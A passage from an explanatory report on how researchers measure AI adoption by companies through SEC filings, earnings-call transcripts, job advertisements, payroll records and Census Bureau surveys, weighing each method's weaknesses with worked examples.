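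The timing may offer another explanation, because Kikuchi dates the start of adoption to the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and rising interest rates were straining many other banks. If banks that wrote about AI were also more exposed to those pressures, the method could attribute damage from the banking crisis to AI. Kikuchi compares adopters with a mix of other banks chosen to match their earlier results, but banks with similar past profits could still differ in their exposure to a new shock.

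Risk warnings are a particular problem for keyword counts because lawyers copy standard wording, or boilerplate, from other companies' filings. Mowshowitz describes S-1s as "mostly repetitious boilerplate". A company also has little reason to delete an old warning, since investors might sue if the risk later came true. The number of companies that mention AI can therefore keep rising even when none of them uses it more. Such warnings score 1 on the scale in Yu and colleagues' study. The insurer Everest received that score for a passage about the cost of complying with new rules on technologies such as AI.

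The terms companies use also change. Cao and colleagues found that "business intelligence" was the most common term on their list in the early 2010s, and that "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" were the top two only from 2018. If a company has used the same forecasting software throughout but now calls it AI, a search for "AI" would count the company as a new adopter.

### Which companies volunteer information about AI

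Cao and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by looking for AI use only in the parts of the 10-K where companies describe their business and discuss their results, keeping risk warnings separate. They then used a version of ChatGPT to determine, from about 800 words around each keyword, whether the passage was about AI and what the company used it for.

The share of US listed companies that disclosed AI in this sense rose from 2.4% in 2010 to 20% in 2023. In 2023, half of the S&P 500 companies in Yu and colleagues' study scored above 1. The gap is unsurprising because the S&P 500 contains only large companies, which are more likely to disclose AI use. Younger companies and those with more cash, less debt and higher market valuations relative to their assets were also more likely to disclose it.

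Cao and colleagues found that companies with a higher proportion of AI specialists on their staff were more likely to disclose AI, and conclude that companies aren't simply following a fashion. But the effect is small. An increase of one percentage point in that proportion, enough to take a company from the average of 0.1% to eleven times the average, raised the probability of disclosure by only 0.6 percentage points.

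The link with AI specialists was not statistically significant for disclosures about using AI to cut costs, which are the most relevant to AI taking over a company's own work. Staff data therefore can't confirm these disclosures, but they may still be true, since a company can cut costs with bought-in software without hiring any specialists.

Cao and colleagues also report that disclosure predicts growth, with sales 16% higher and staff numbers 14% higher in the following year. However, they compare the level of next year's sales across companies in the same broad industry and year, after allowing for assets and other characteristics. If one company sells $116 million of goods every year and mentions AI, while another with equal assets sells $100 million every year and doesn't, this method would associate disclosure with 16% higher sales even though neither company is growing. The result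 shows that companies that disclose AI tend to sell more than similar companies that don't, but not that their sales go on to rise faster. To show that, researchers would have to compare each company's sales before and after it began to disclose.

### Would a disclosure rule produce a comparable figure?

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted on 4 December 2025 to recommend new disclosures about AI. Companies would have to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, and report any material effects it has on their operations. The vote was 14 in favour and two against, with two abstentions, according to the committee's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*. The committee can only advise the SEC, whose chairman, Paul Atkins, has generally preferred to rely on existing rules about material information rather than add requirements for each new subject.

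The recommendation would make it harder for companies like Netflix to stay silent. It would also help investors follow a single company over time, if the company kept its definition of AI the same. But it wouldn't let investors compare AI's share of output across companies, because each company would write its own definition and none would have to state a unit or a total.

Two insurers with identical software could both follow the rule and still publish very different figures. One might count only generative AI, which drafts letters for 10% of its claims. The other might include an older statistical model that checks every claim for fraud, and report that it uses AI on 100% of claims. An insurer might also decide that AI's effects weren't material and report nothing, so the companies that did report would be unrepresentative.

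To make companies' figures comparable, the SEC would have to choose the unit, the total and the rule for attributing output to AI. It could ask insurers for the percentage of claims settled without any employee working on them. That measure wouldn't suit a drug company or a software developer, so the SEC would need a different one for each industry and would have to revise it as the work changed.

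Annual reporting would also be slow. Large listed companies have 60 days after their financial year ends to file a 10-K, so investors might not learn about a change in January until about fourteen months later.

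## What executives say about AI on earnings calls

Investors can learn about a change much sooner from an earnings call than from a 10-K. A company that hands work over to AI in January can mention it when it presents its first-quarter results, usually in April or May. Researchers can buy transcripts of the calls from data firms and search them. Executives seldom say what share of the company's work AI does, so researchers mostly count the sentences or companies that mention AI.

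### How the St. Louis Fed labelled 900,000 sentences

*AI and Productivity* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, a regional bank of the US central bank, draws on about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 US listed companies between 2000 and 2025. The researchers first extracted every sentence with a word related to productivity, such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. The search also picked up irrelevant remarks, such as a reference to a "productive meeting".

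The researchers then used a small language model, Qwen3-3B, to filter out passages that weren't about the company's productivity. This left 910,955 sentences, fewer than two per call on average. The model also labelled whether each remaining passage involved AI, whether productivity was rising, falling or unchanged, and whether the speaker meant the past, the present or the future.

If a retailer's chief executive says, "Our AI scheduling tool should make our stores more efficient next year," the right labels are "AI", "rising" and "future". If she says a year later that AI scheduling made the stores more efficient last quarter, only the tense label changes. The search would probably miss "AI now answers half our customers' calls" because it contains no productivity word, even though it states AI's share of the work.

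Executives mentioned AI in 1.5% of their sentences about productivity on earnings calls in the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in 15.6% three years later, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*. The share rose quickly in 2023, levelled off in 2024 and accelerated in 2025. It doesn't measure how much of any productivity gain comes from AI.

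About 95% of the AI sentences described productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the others. About 95% of the AI sentences also referred to the future, compared with roughly 75% of the others.

### Promises and results

Tense is the most useful of the three labels for a forecaster. The direction label can hardly rise further, and few executives would tell investors that AI had made their staff less productive. The AI label can rise just because AI is in the news. But an executive can honestly report a past gain only after something has changed at the company. Past-tense claims are also riskier to invent, because the legal protection for honest forecasts doesn't cover them.

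Only about 5% of sentences about AI described the past or present. If that held at the end of 2025, about 1 in 130 productivity sentences described an effect of AI that had already happened or was under way, and nearly 30 times as many described past or present productivity unrelated to AI. The St. Louis Fed found the same emphasis on the future in 2023 and 2025, although AI improved greatly in between.

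About 25% of the other productivity sentences are about the past or present, compared with 5% of the AI sentences. If the AI figure rose to a similar level, that would suggest that companies had begun to see results, especially if the companies that had made promises reported gains. It wouldn't show how large the gains were. Executives probably moved from promises to results with earlier software too, so the rise alone wouldn't distinguish transformative AI from a useful new tool.

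The percentage could also hide real progress. An executive who reports that AI cut costs by 8% last year and promises another 10% next year adds one past-tense sentence and one future-tense sentence. If every success leads to a new promise, most sentences about AI will stay in the future tense however large the gains become. The number of past-tense AI sentences per call would be a better measure.

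The St. Louis Fed doesn't publish an accuracy rate for its labels, and tense can be hard to judge. "We are rolling out AI to improve efficiency" describes present work and a future gain. The search also covered whole transcripts, so analysts' questions may inflate the future share. For example, an analyst asking "When will AI make you more efficient?" could count as a positive sentence about the future.

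If the model recognised only half of the sentences about past or present effects and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 10% instead of 5%, and promises would still far outnumber reported effects. This kind of error also wouldn't hide the trend as long as the error rate stayed the same, since the measured share would double if the true share doubled.

### Talk that resembles research

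In *Research in Commotion*, Soto (2025) looked for technical substance instead of keywords. Software converts each of a company's responses on a call into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. It does the same for the abstracts of the 100 most cited computer science papers from each of the previous three years. A company's score, which Soto calls the AIR Index, is the average similarity between its responses and those abstracts.

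The index is designed to measure AI research and development, so it is a poor measure of how much routine work AI has taken over. Cerence, which makes software for cars, scored highly in 2023 for a passage about large language models and their architecture. A bank that said in plain English that AI settles most of its customers' complaints would probably score lower, although its statement would be more useful for measuring AI's share of work.

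Soto found that after a large rise in a company's score (one standard deviation), growth in its capital spending was about one percentage point higher, starting in the next quarter and lasting about a year. Soto found no significant effect on sales per employee or staff numbers over the following three years. The link with investment was slightly stronger in data that ended in 2015 or 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A rise in the index may therefore be an early sign of investment, but it is a poor warning of transformative AI because the link also held during ordinary technological change.

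### Adoption in 90 countries

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026), presented at a Bank of Finland conference in June, measures AI adoption by companies in more than 90 countries. Rice and Guerrini searched 340,361 earnings calls for AI-related terms, then used a language model to judge whether each passage showed the company itself using, testing or investing in AI. The measure counts a trial of a customer service chatbot, for example, but not a remark that AI is on everyone's mind.

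A company counts as a "sustained" adopter after two consecutive quarters with such evidence. This rule excludes many companies that mention AI once because an analyst asked about it. However, adopters keep that status permanently, so the measure can't detect when a company stops using AI.

By the end of 2025, sustained adoption was about 86% in China, 53% in the UK, 43% in the US and 32% in the rest of Europe. The Chinese figure doesn't fit the breakdown by industry, in which no Chinese sector is above 43%. A national average can't be higher than the figure for every sector, so the two charts probably use different denominators. One might count only companies still holding calls in late 2025, and the other every company in the data since 2010. The UK figures have a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, so the ranking of countries deserves little weight.

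The split between internal and customer-facing use is more informative. In 2015, 80% of the companies with evidence of AI use discussed using it only in their products or other customer-facing features. By the end of 2025, 46% discussed both kinds of use and about 20% discussed only internal use, such as back-office work, so around two thirds described AI doing some of the company's own work. The split is imperfect, because a chatbot that answers customers is customer-facing but may also replace the work of support staff.

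Rice and Guerrini also matched 1,296 AI adopters with similar companies that hadn't adopted AI. Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of the matched companies. Afterwards it grew about 1.6 points faster, while adopters' headcount grew 0.7 points more slowly. They interpret this as a sign that AI has begun to replace labour.

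The evidence for a change in revenue per employee is fairly good, though the later gain is only marginally significant by itself. The evidence for a change in hiring is weaker. Employment was already growing 0.3 points more slowly at adopters before ChatGPT, and the margins of error are too wide to distinguish a gap of 0.3 points from one of 0.7. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that companies planning to restructure may also have been more likely to talk about AI.

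### Separating spending from benefits

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026), a study of whether remote work prepared companies for generative AI, labels investment in AI separately from results, because a company that has bought AI may not have benefited from it yet. A language model first discards passages about market trends or AI products that the company sells. It then determines whether the remaining passages show the company investing in AI, reporting benefits or reporting problems. In a final "skeptic audit", the model checks that its quotations are in the transcript and withdraws labels based on vague enthusiasm.

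Under these rules, "we're excited about AI" counts as neither an investment nor a benefit, while a statement that the company gave its developers a coding assistant and cut review time by 40% counts as both.

Schubert compared the share of companies in each industry that had adopted generative AI, according to their 2024 earnings calls, with the share that mentioned it in job advertisements. One measure accounted for 45% of the variation in the other. Since companies write job advertisements for workers rather than investors, this is useful evidence that ranking industries by adoption on the calls gives roughly the right order. Schubert warns that the method may still understate or overstate the level of adoption.

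A single passage is enough to count a company as an adopter for the whole year, so one error by the model can misclassify a company. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 1 in 50 irrelevant passages, and a company's calls contain ten irrelevant passages a quarter. If the errors are independent, the company has a 55% chance of being wrongly counted as an adopter within a year. The audit should make such errors rarer, but companies that talk about AI a lot will still have more chances to be misclassified.

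Schubert checked 25 passages by hand for each technology and year, then used the mistakes to improve the instructions, so the check wasn't an independent test of the final instructions. Rice and Guerrini reported more about their errors. Their model agreed with human labels on 87% of 500 sentences. Agreement was at least 94% among sentences with the highest confidence scores and 71% among those it accepted with scores in the 70s.

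### Do companies that praise AI invest more?

In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026) tested whether companies that speak positively about AI also invest more. Kalyani also worked on the St. Louis Fed study. The paper scores each call by counting the positive words minus the negative words in sentences that mention AI, then dividing by the total number of sentences in the call. Companies that scored well above the long-run average counted as "AI-positive", and almost 25% of US listed companies did so by the third quarter of 2025.

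Word lists can misclassify a sentence's tone. "AI helps us detect fraud and reduce losses" would probably score as negative, because "fraud" and "losses" are negative words in financial dictionaries. An insurer with a successful fraud detector could therefore appear pessimistic about AI.

Kalyani and Li found that total investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by other companies in the first three quarters of 2025. They compared each group's combined investment, so the result depends heavily on the largest companies. For example, if 100 AI-positive companies invest $120 billion in total and four of them account for $90 billion, a 40% increase by those four alone would raise the group's investment by 30%.

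The real data look much like this example. AI-positive companies added 11 percentage points to capital spending growth in 2025, and the largest 1% of companies by assets accounted for 10 of those points. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which were building data centres and other AI infrastructure. Many other AI-positive companies didn't increase investment much.

The investment figures therefore confirm that a few technology giants expect demand for AI to grow, but they don't show that most companies that praise AI are acting on what they say. Soto's estimate is more relevant to a typical company because it counts each company once, however much it spends. He found a far smaller effect. But a company that rents AI from Microsoft or Amazon usually records the fee as a running cost instead of an investment, so flat capital spending is weak evidence that smaller companies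 aren't using AI.

### How many companies give a number

A quantified benefit is harder to fake than general optimism, so investment banks count the companies that report one. The counts here cover the S&P 500. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2026) gives the data firm FactSet's count of companies that mention AI at all. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* (2026) and The Corner's *25 per cent of S&P companies already reporting measurable benefits from AI* give Morgan Stanley's counts. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) give Goldman Sachs' counts.

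Morgan Stanley dates its counts by when the calls took place, while Goldman Sachs uses the quarter companies were reporting on. The table puts both on the same calendar.

| What counts | Who counted | Calls in early 2026 | Calls in spring 2026 | Calls in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of "AI" | FactSet | 334 companies | 337 companies (68%) | – |
| At least one quantified benefit | Morgan Stanley | 25% | About 25% | – |
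| Quantified productivity effect on a specific use, such as coding | Goldman Sachs | 10% | – | 11% |
| Quantified effect on earnings | Goldman Sachs | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Morgan Stanley's count is more than double Goldman Sachs's partly because it includes benefits such as revenue growth and new lines of business. A company that sells AI could therefore qualify without using AI for any of its own work. Morgan Stanley also searches transcripts of investor conferences, which give executives more occasions to mention a number.

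The two series also suggest different trends. Morgan Stanley's count rose from 13% in early 2025 to 25% a year later and then stopped rising. Goldman Sachs's count rose only from 10% to 11%, a difference of about five companies, which a few borderline cases could explain.

Morgan Stanley also publishes a higher figure for companies its analysts consider AI adopters. *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of North American adopters cited a quantified benefit in late 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. But the analysts review who counts as an adopter every six months, partly based on what companies say on calls. A company that announces a measured benefit is therefore more likely to be counted as an adopter, which raises the percentage.

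The same report found that adopters' operating margins widened by 3.1 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, about twice as much as margins in a global share index. The adopters include companies that sell AI as well as use it, and analysts may have added some to the group after their profits had improved. Goldman Sachs found no significant difference in earnings growth between companies that quantified AI productivity gains in the summer of 2026 and the rest of the S&P 500.

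The companies that did quantify a productivity gain on the early 2026 calls reported a median of about 30%, mostly in customer support and software development. Companies with disappointing results had little reason to volunteer them, so the typical gain was probably smaller. An insurer whose support staff account for 10% of its costs can cut total costs by only about 2.3%, even if each of them does handle 30% more enquiries.

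The Next Web's *A quarter of the S&P now claims measurable AI benefits* (2026) argues that outsiders can check a claim only if it gives a figure, a function and a baseline. "AI saved us $50 million" gives no function or baseline. "AI cut the cost of settling a motor claim from $60 to $45 since 2024" gives all three, and analysts could ask about it again the next quarter. Counting only such claims would produce a lower but far more useful total.

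### Changing words and missing companies

As in 10-Ks, changes in the words for AI can create false trends. According to the St. Louis Fed, "generative AI" was the most common two-word AI phrase in 2023, but by 2025 executives were increasingly saying "using AI" and "AI tools". This may reflect a move from curiosity to use, although "using AI" can also describe a plan, as in "we plan on using AI". Kalyani and Li's search terms include "ChatGPT" but not "Copilot", the name of Microsoft's AI assistant, so they would miss a company that mentions only Copilot. Adding "agents" to the list would catch mentions of more recent AI systems, but also insurers' mentions of their human agents. Executives may also stop mentioning AI once it becomes ordinary, so AI's share of sentences about productivity could fall while its share of the work keeps rising.

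Prepared remarks make small changes in wording even harder to interpret. Executives and their advisers write them in advance and can reuse passages, so one decision about how to present the company may look like new evidence each quarter.

Calls also exclude private companies. Kalyani and Li note that listed companies account for about 60% of US business investment, so calls cover much of the economy. But calls leave out most small businesses and many large professional firms. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI held earnings calls in the years these studies cover. If the first signs of transformative AI came from automating AI research, calls could have revealed them only at listed developers such as Alphabet and Meta.

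## What job advertisements and payrolls show

Job advertisements provide data on private companies, which seldom hold earnings calls. Companies write them for applicants rather than investors, and data firms collect them continuously. Companies rarely state in an advertisement how much of their work AI does, so researchers look at which employers ask for AI skills and which jobs they stop advertising.

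### Three insurers with the same AI share

Suppose three insurers each use AI to draft 60% of their letters to customers. Each used to advertise 100 jobs a year, 40 of them for claims clerks, and none of the advertisements mentioned AI. The insurers introduce AI in different ways:

| What the insurer does | Jobs it now advertises | Advertisements that mention AI | Share that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
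| Builds its own system and hires ten machine learning engineers | 110 | 10 | 9% |
| Buys a service and asks new clerks for experience with AI | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Buys a service and stops replacing clerks who leave | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose only one of several insurers has replaced workers with AI. It has stopped hiring clerks, and none of its job advertisements ask for AI skills. A researcher who counts only advertisements that ask for those skills would conclude that this insurer doesn't use AI. Counting all advertisements would show the drop in hiring, but that count would also fall if the insurer lost customers or expected a recession.

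The AI share of a company's job advertisements can also rise because the company advertises fewer other jobs, not because it wants more AI specialists. If that insurer had always advertised three data science jobs a year, cutting its total advertisements from 100 to 60 would raise the AI share from 3% to 5%.

### How to build a measure from advertisements

Much of the US research uses data from Burning Glass, now part of Lightcast. Burning Glass gathered advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites and removed duplicates (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*). The data cover 60–70% of all US vacancies, according to *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024). But about a third of the advertisements don't name the employer, mostly because recruitment websites hide it, so company-level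 figures omit them. Researchers also choose which advertisements to keep. Schubert, for example, drops those for internships and part-time jobs, and those from staffing agencies.

The next step is to decide which skills count as AI. Acemoglu and colleagues used a fixed list of about thirty, such as speech recognition and neural networks. A fixed list goes out of date, and theirs has no entry for AI agents. Lightcast updates its list every year and counts an advertisement if it asks for at least one skill on the list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). Data revisions can also change the figures for past years, so joining numbers from different editions into one series is unsafe.

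Babina and colleagues scored about 15,000 skills instead of using a fixed list. A skill's score is the fraction of advertisements asking for it that also mention AI, machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9, and Microsoft Office scores 0.003. An advertisement counts as AI-related if the skills it asks for have an average score above 0.1.

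An advertisement that asks for TensorFlow and four skills as ordinary as Microsoft Office averages 0.18, so it counts. With nine ordinary skills instead of four, the average falls to 0.09 and the advertisement doesn't count, though the job may be the same. Under Lightcast's rule, both advertisements would count if TensorFlow was on Lightcast's list.

Finally, the researcher divides the number of AI-related advertisements each company posted in a month or year by its total for that period. Monthly figures are very noisy for small companies, because if a company advertises ten jobs in a month, one advertisement moves its share by 10 percentage points.

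### What AI hiring predicted before ChatGPT

The two foundational studies cover 2010 to 2018 and seem to disagree about whether AI reduces hiring. Acemoglu and colleagues compared workplaces by their exposure to AI, or how much of their work AI could do, based on the jobs they advertised in 2010–12. They left out the technology and professional services sectors, which often sell AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues found that advertisements for AI jobs grew about 16% more at workplaces with one standard deviation more exposure to AI, roughly the gap between finance and mining, while advertisements for other jobs grew about 14% less. Among workplaces of the same company, the difference in advertisements for other jobs was only about 5%, and one of the three exposure indexes showed no consistent effect. They found no effect on employment in whole industries or occupations.

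Babina and colleagues instead compared companies by how many AI specialists they employed, using a database of CVs as well as job advertisements. Companies whose share of AI specialists rose sharply (by one standard deviation) grew more over the eight years, by about 20% in sales and 18% in employment. The growth came two to three years after the investment in AI, mainly through new products and at companies that were already large.

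The results are compatible because one study measures what AI could do and the other measures who hired people to build it. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that workplaces advertising more AI jobs tended to advertise more other jobs too, perhaps because they were growing anyway. Babina and colleagues tried to rule out that explanation by using companies' earlier hiring links with universities strong in AI research, which made AI graduates easier to recruit. Companies with such links still grew faster.

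AI hiring was a fairly good leading indicator of a company's growth in those years, but not of its productivity. The share of AI jobs rose more than sevenfold, yet Babina and colleagues found no link between AI investment and sales per worker. A forecaster who treated a steep rise in AI hiring as a sign of transformative AI would have raised a false alarm in 2018.

### What employers advertise now

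AI skills appeared in 2.6% of US job advertisements in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Lightcast data. The share was 13.2% in the information sector, up from 7.8% a year earlier, and 1.3% in transport and warehousing. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, counts any mention of AI and reported a higher share, 4.2%, at the end of 2025.

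Many of those mentions have little to do with the job. The Indeed Hiring Lab examined the words around AI terms in advertisements from July 2024 to June 2025. Of the advertisements that mentioned AI, about 52% were about building or directly using it, 14% were about AI recruitment tools, and about a quarter gave no clear context ("we are an AI-first company"). In food preparation, 95% of the mentions concerned recruitment. A restaurant that uses a chatbot only to screen applicants therefore counts in the 4.2%.

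Indeed's measure also follows the market for technology jobs. It peaked in early 2022, then fell as employers cut back on data and computing roles. It was still falling when ChatGPT came out, and it began to recover only in mid-2023.

Software jobs are a good test of whether a high AI share leads to fewer advertisements. Indeed carried 14% more software job advertisements in April 2026 than a year earlier, and more than 47% mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026). AI's share of new code at Google rose to 75% over roughly the same period. Even after the increase in advertisements, there were 27.5% fewer in June than before the pandemic, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Lower coding costs may explain the increase by making more projects worth starting, or employers may just have been recovering from an unusually deep slump.

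National figures can also reflect the decisions of very few companies. In Australia, 6.2% of advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI in February 2026, nearly double the share a year earlier. But 1% of employers posted almost two thirds of those advertisements, according to IT Brief Australia, and only 8.5% had posted any.

### The Carnegie Mellon and Larridin study

In *Do AI Adoption Signals Predict Company Performance?*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested job advertisements alongside other measures of AI adoption at about 500 large US companies. The Carnegie Mellon University team worked with Larridin, a company that sells AI measurement. Larridin sponsored the study and supplied some of the scores being tested, so it had an interest in the result.

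The team collected 30,861 advertisements from 536 companies in June and July 2026. A language model sorted them by whether the job involved building AI, using AI, leading AI work or none of these. A company's score was the share of its advertisements for jobs building AI. In a test on 657 advertisements, the model agreed with Larridin's labels for about 90% of these builder jobs. That is good agreement, but the test would not reveal mistakes that both systems made.

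Companies' scores in June and July had a correlation of only 0.54, even though the two collection periods overlapped by a week. Much of the difference is likely to be noise, because companies probably don't change their AI hiring that quickly. The team usually retrieved at most 25 advertisements per company each month. If 10% of a company's jobs are for AI builders, a random sample of 25 will usually contain between one and four of them, which gives a score from 4% to 16%.

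The score had no significant relationship with revenue growth. This is weak evidence about whether AI hiring predicts growth, because the team collected the advertisements after the quarter whose revenue it measured. Only 212 companies had enough data for the full comparison.

The best predictor of revenue growth was how concretely a company's 10-K described its use of AI. Growth was 8 percentage points higher at companies with the most concrete descriptions than at those with the least concrete, after allowing for sector, size and earlier growth. The link was not statistically significant among the 196 companies with data on every measure, though the smaller sample may explain that. Fast-growing companies may also have more to describe because they can afford more AI projects.

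Larridin's own overall score was a weaker predictor, with no significant link to growth after allowing for company size. The paper nevertheless says that "the measurement thesis is validated", based on simpler comparisons in which large companies tend to have both higher scores and faster growth. None of the measures predicted profit margins or share prices.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show whom companies employ, so they are a useful check on job advertisements. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month. They followed the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and divided occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model.

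| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. For every 100 young workers in each group in 2022, there are now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the others. The 19% is the gap between the two groups, not the share of exposed jobs lost, which is 11%. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

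The gap arose mostly because companies hired fewer young people. Workers in exposed jobs didn't quit or lose their jobs more often than before. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and base pay hardly changed.

Exposure scores are assigned to occupations, so they don't measure AI's share of a company's output. A claims clerk has the same score at an insurer where AI drafts every letter as at one that has banned AI. ADP's data don't identify the companies, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't match each company's employment to its use of AI.

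Records of how people use Claude provide indirect evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but showed no such pattern where people mainly use it to help them work. Young workers in the most exposed jobs also fared worst in the states that use Claude most. This makes AI a more plausible cause, but those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

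### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs could also explain weaker hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, using companies with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Employment gap for workers aged 22–25, in percentage points |
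|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, partly because the jobs they hit hardest, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss some of the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

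A correction after employers hired too many office workers during the pandemic doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, but had lost that advantage by November 2022. A simple correction should have stopped there, yet the exposed group fell about 17 points further. Leaving out technology companies also made little difference, so over-hiring in that sector can't explain most of the gap.

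Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Controlling for it halves the gap, which could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates' jobs. But language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

The gap was also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, but not for education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found work at employers outside the ADP sample, which has few very small businesses. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also explain part of the difference.

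AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some American office jobs, but the 19% figure is better read as an upper estimate of its effect than a central one.

### What hiring can reveal early

A company that needs fewer people can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks, 20 of whom leave each year, and it stops replacing them in January. Its advertisements for clerks disappear at once, but its payroll is only 5% smaller by the end of March. National employment figures would barely change unless many other companies did the same.

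Job advertisements show changes sooner than payrolls do, but they are less reliable because employers don't fill every job they advertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that generative AI may encourage employers to post jobs they have less intention of filling. If advertisements and hiring both fell, with the falls concentrated in the tasks that AI does best, that would be much stronger evidence than a fall in either alone.

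Both sources miss AI that existing staff use. If a company's accountants start giving half their work to a chatbot, the company may have no reason to advertise a job. Schubert's measure captures AI only when an employer writes it into a job description, so it misses employees who experiment on their own. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about companies that buy AI from outside and don't hire specialists to run it. These omissions matter more now than in 2018, because a company can rent a capable AI agent without employing anyone who could build one.

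Hiring data would be least useful if transformative AI began with the automation of AI research. AI developers have always advertised for AI specialists, so the share of their advertisements that mention AI has little room to rise. They may also keep hiring as they automate, so a developer whose agents had taken over most of its experiments could look to an outsider like any other growing technology company.

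## What firms answer when surveyed

Surveys can detect AI use that doesn't appear in job advertisements, and they can reach the small businesses that earnings calls leave out. However, most surveys ask only whether a company uses AI. Those that ask about its effects rely on estimates that few companies can check.

### Four questions for one insurer

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft 60% of its letters to customers, and writing letters used to take 10% of its staff's time.

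| Question | The insurer's answer | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Do you use AI? | Yes | Adoption |
| What share of your work does AI do? | 60% of letters, or 6% of working time | AI share |
| How much has AI raised output per worker? | About 2% | Uplift, as the insurer perceives it |
| What effect do you expect next year? | Another 5% | A forecast |

The insurer would also answer yes to the adoption question if AI drafted only one letter a month. AI's share of its output depends on whether it counts letters or hours of work.

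Uplift gets harder to estimate the longer a company uses AI. Goldschlag points out that after years of use, a company will also have retrained its staff and changed its systems, so its managers can no longer tell which change caused which result. Surveys about AI's effects may therefore become less reliable just as those effects become large.

### Three wordings of the Census Bureau's question

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. Each business receives it once every twelve weeks, and about 10% to 15% reply. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes how the Bureau has changed the survey's question about AI.

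| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Businesses' answers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2025 | AI in "producing goods or services" | "Yes" rose from 3.7% to about 10% |
| November 2025 to mid-October 2026 | AI in "any of its business functions" | "Yes" rose from 17.3% to 24.6% |
| Since 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | "Do not know" reached 13.9% |

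The 24.6% figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It covers the two weeks to 4 October and is the last reading under the old name. The rise of about 7 percentage points in eleven months is evidence that adoption has spread, because the wording stayed the same throughout.

The earlier jump from 10% to 17% came mostly from a change in the question's wording. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November 2025, so the old and new questions never ran side by side. But Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption had grown by 68% in the year to September. That is about 4 points a year, so two months of growth would have added less than one point. The rest of the jump probably came from businesses that used AI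 for tasks like bookkeeping or advertising but not for making what they sell.

The Bureau adopted the name "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order from President Trump. It also replaced the examples "machine learning" and "voice recognition" with more everyday uses, such as generating marketing material. The new examples might raise reported use, since a shop owner who writes advertisements with a chatbot might now recognise that as a use of AI, but the unfamiliar name might lower it by putting other owners off.

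More businesses now answer "do not know", according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name is the reason. If some of them would previously have said yes, measured adoption could fall without any business giving up AI. The Bureau could have measured the effect by sending the old wording to half the businesses for one round. Without that test, forecasters should treat the data from October 2026 onward as a new series and not join it to the old one.

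### Counting firms, staff or payments

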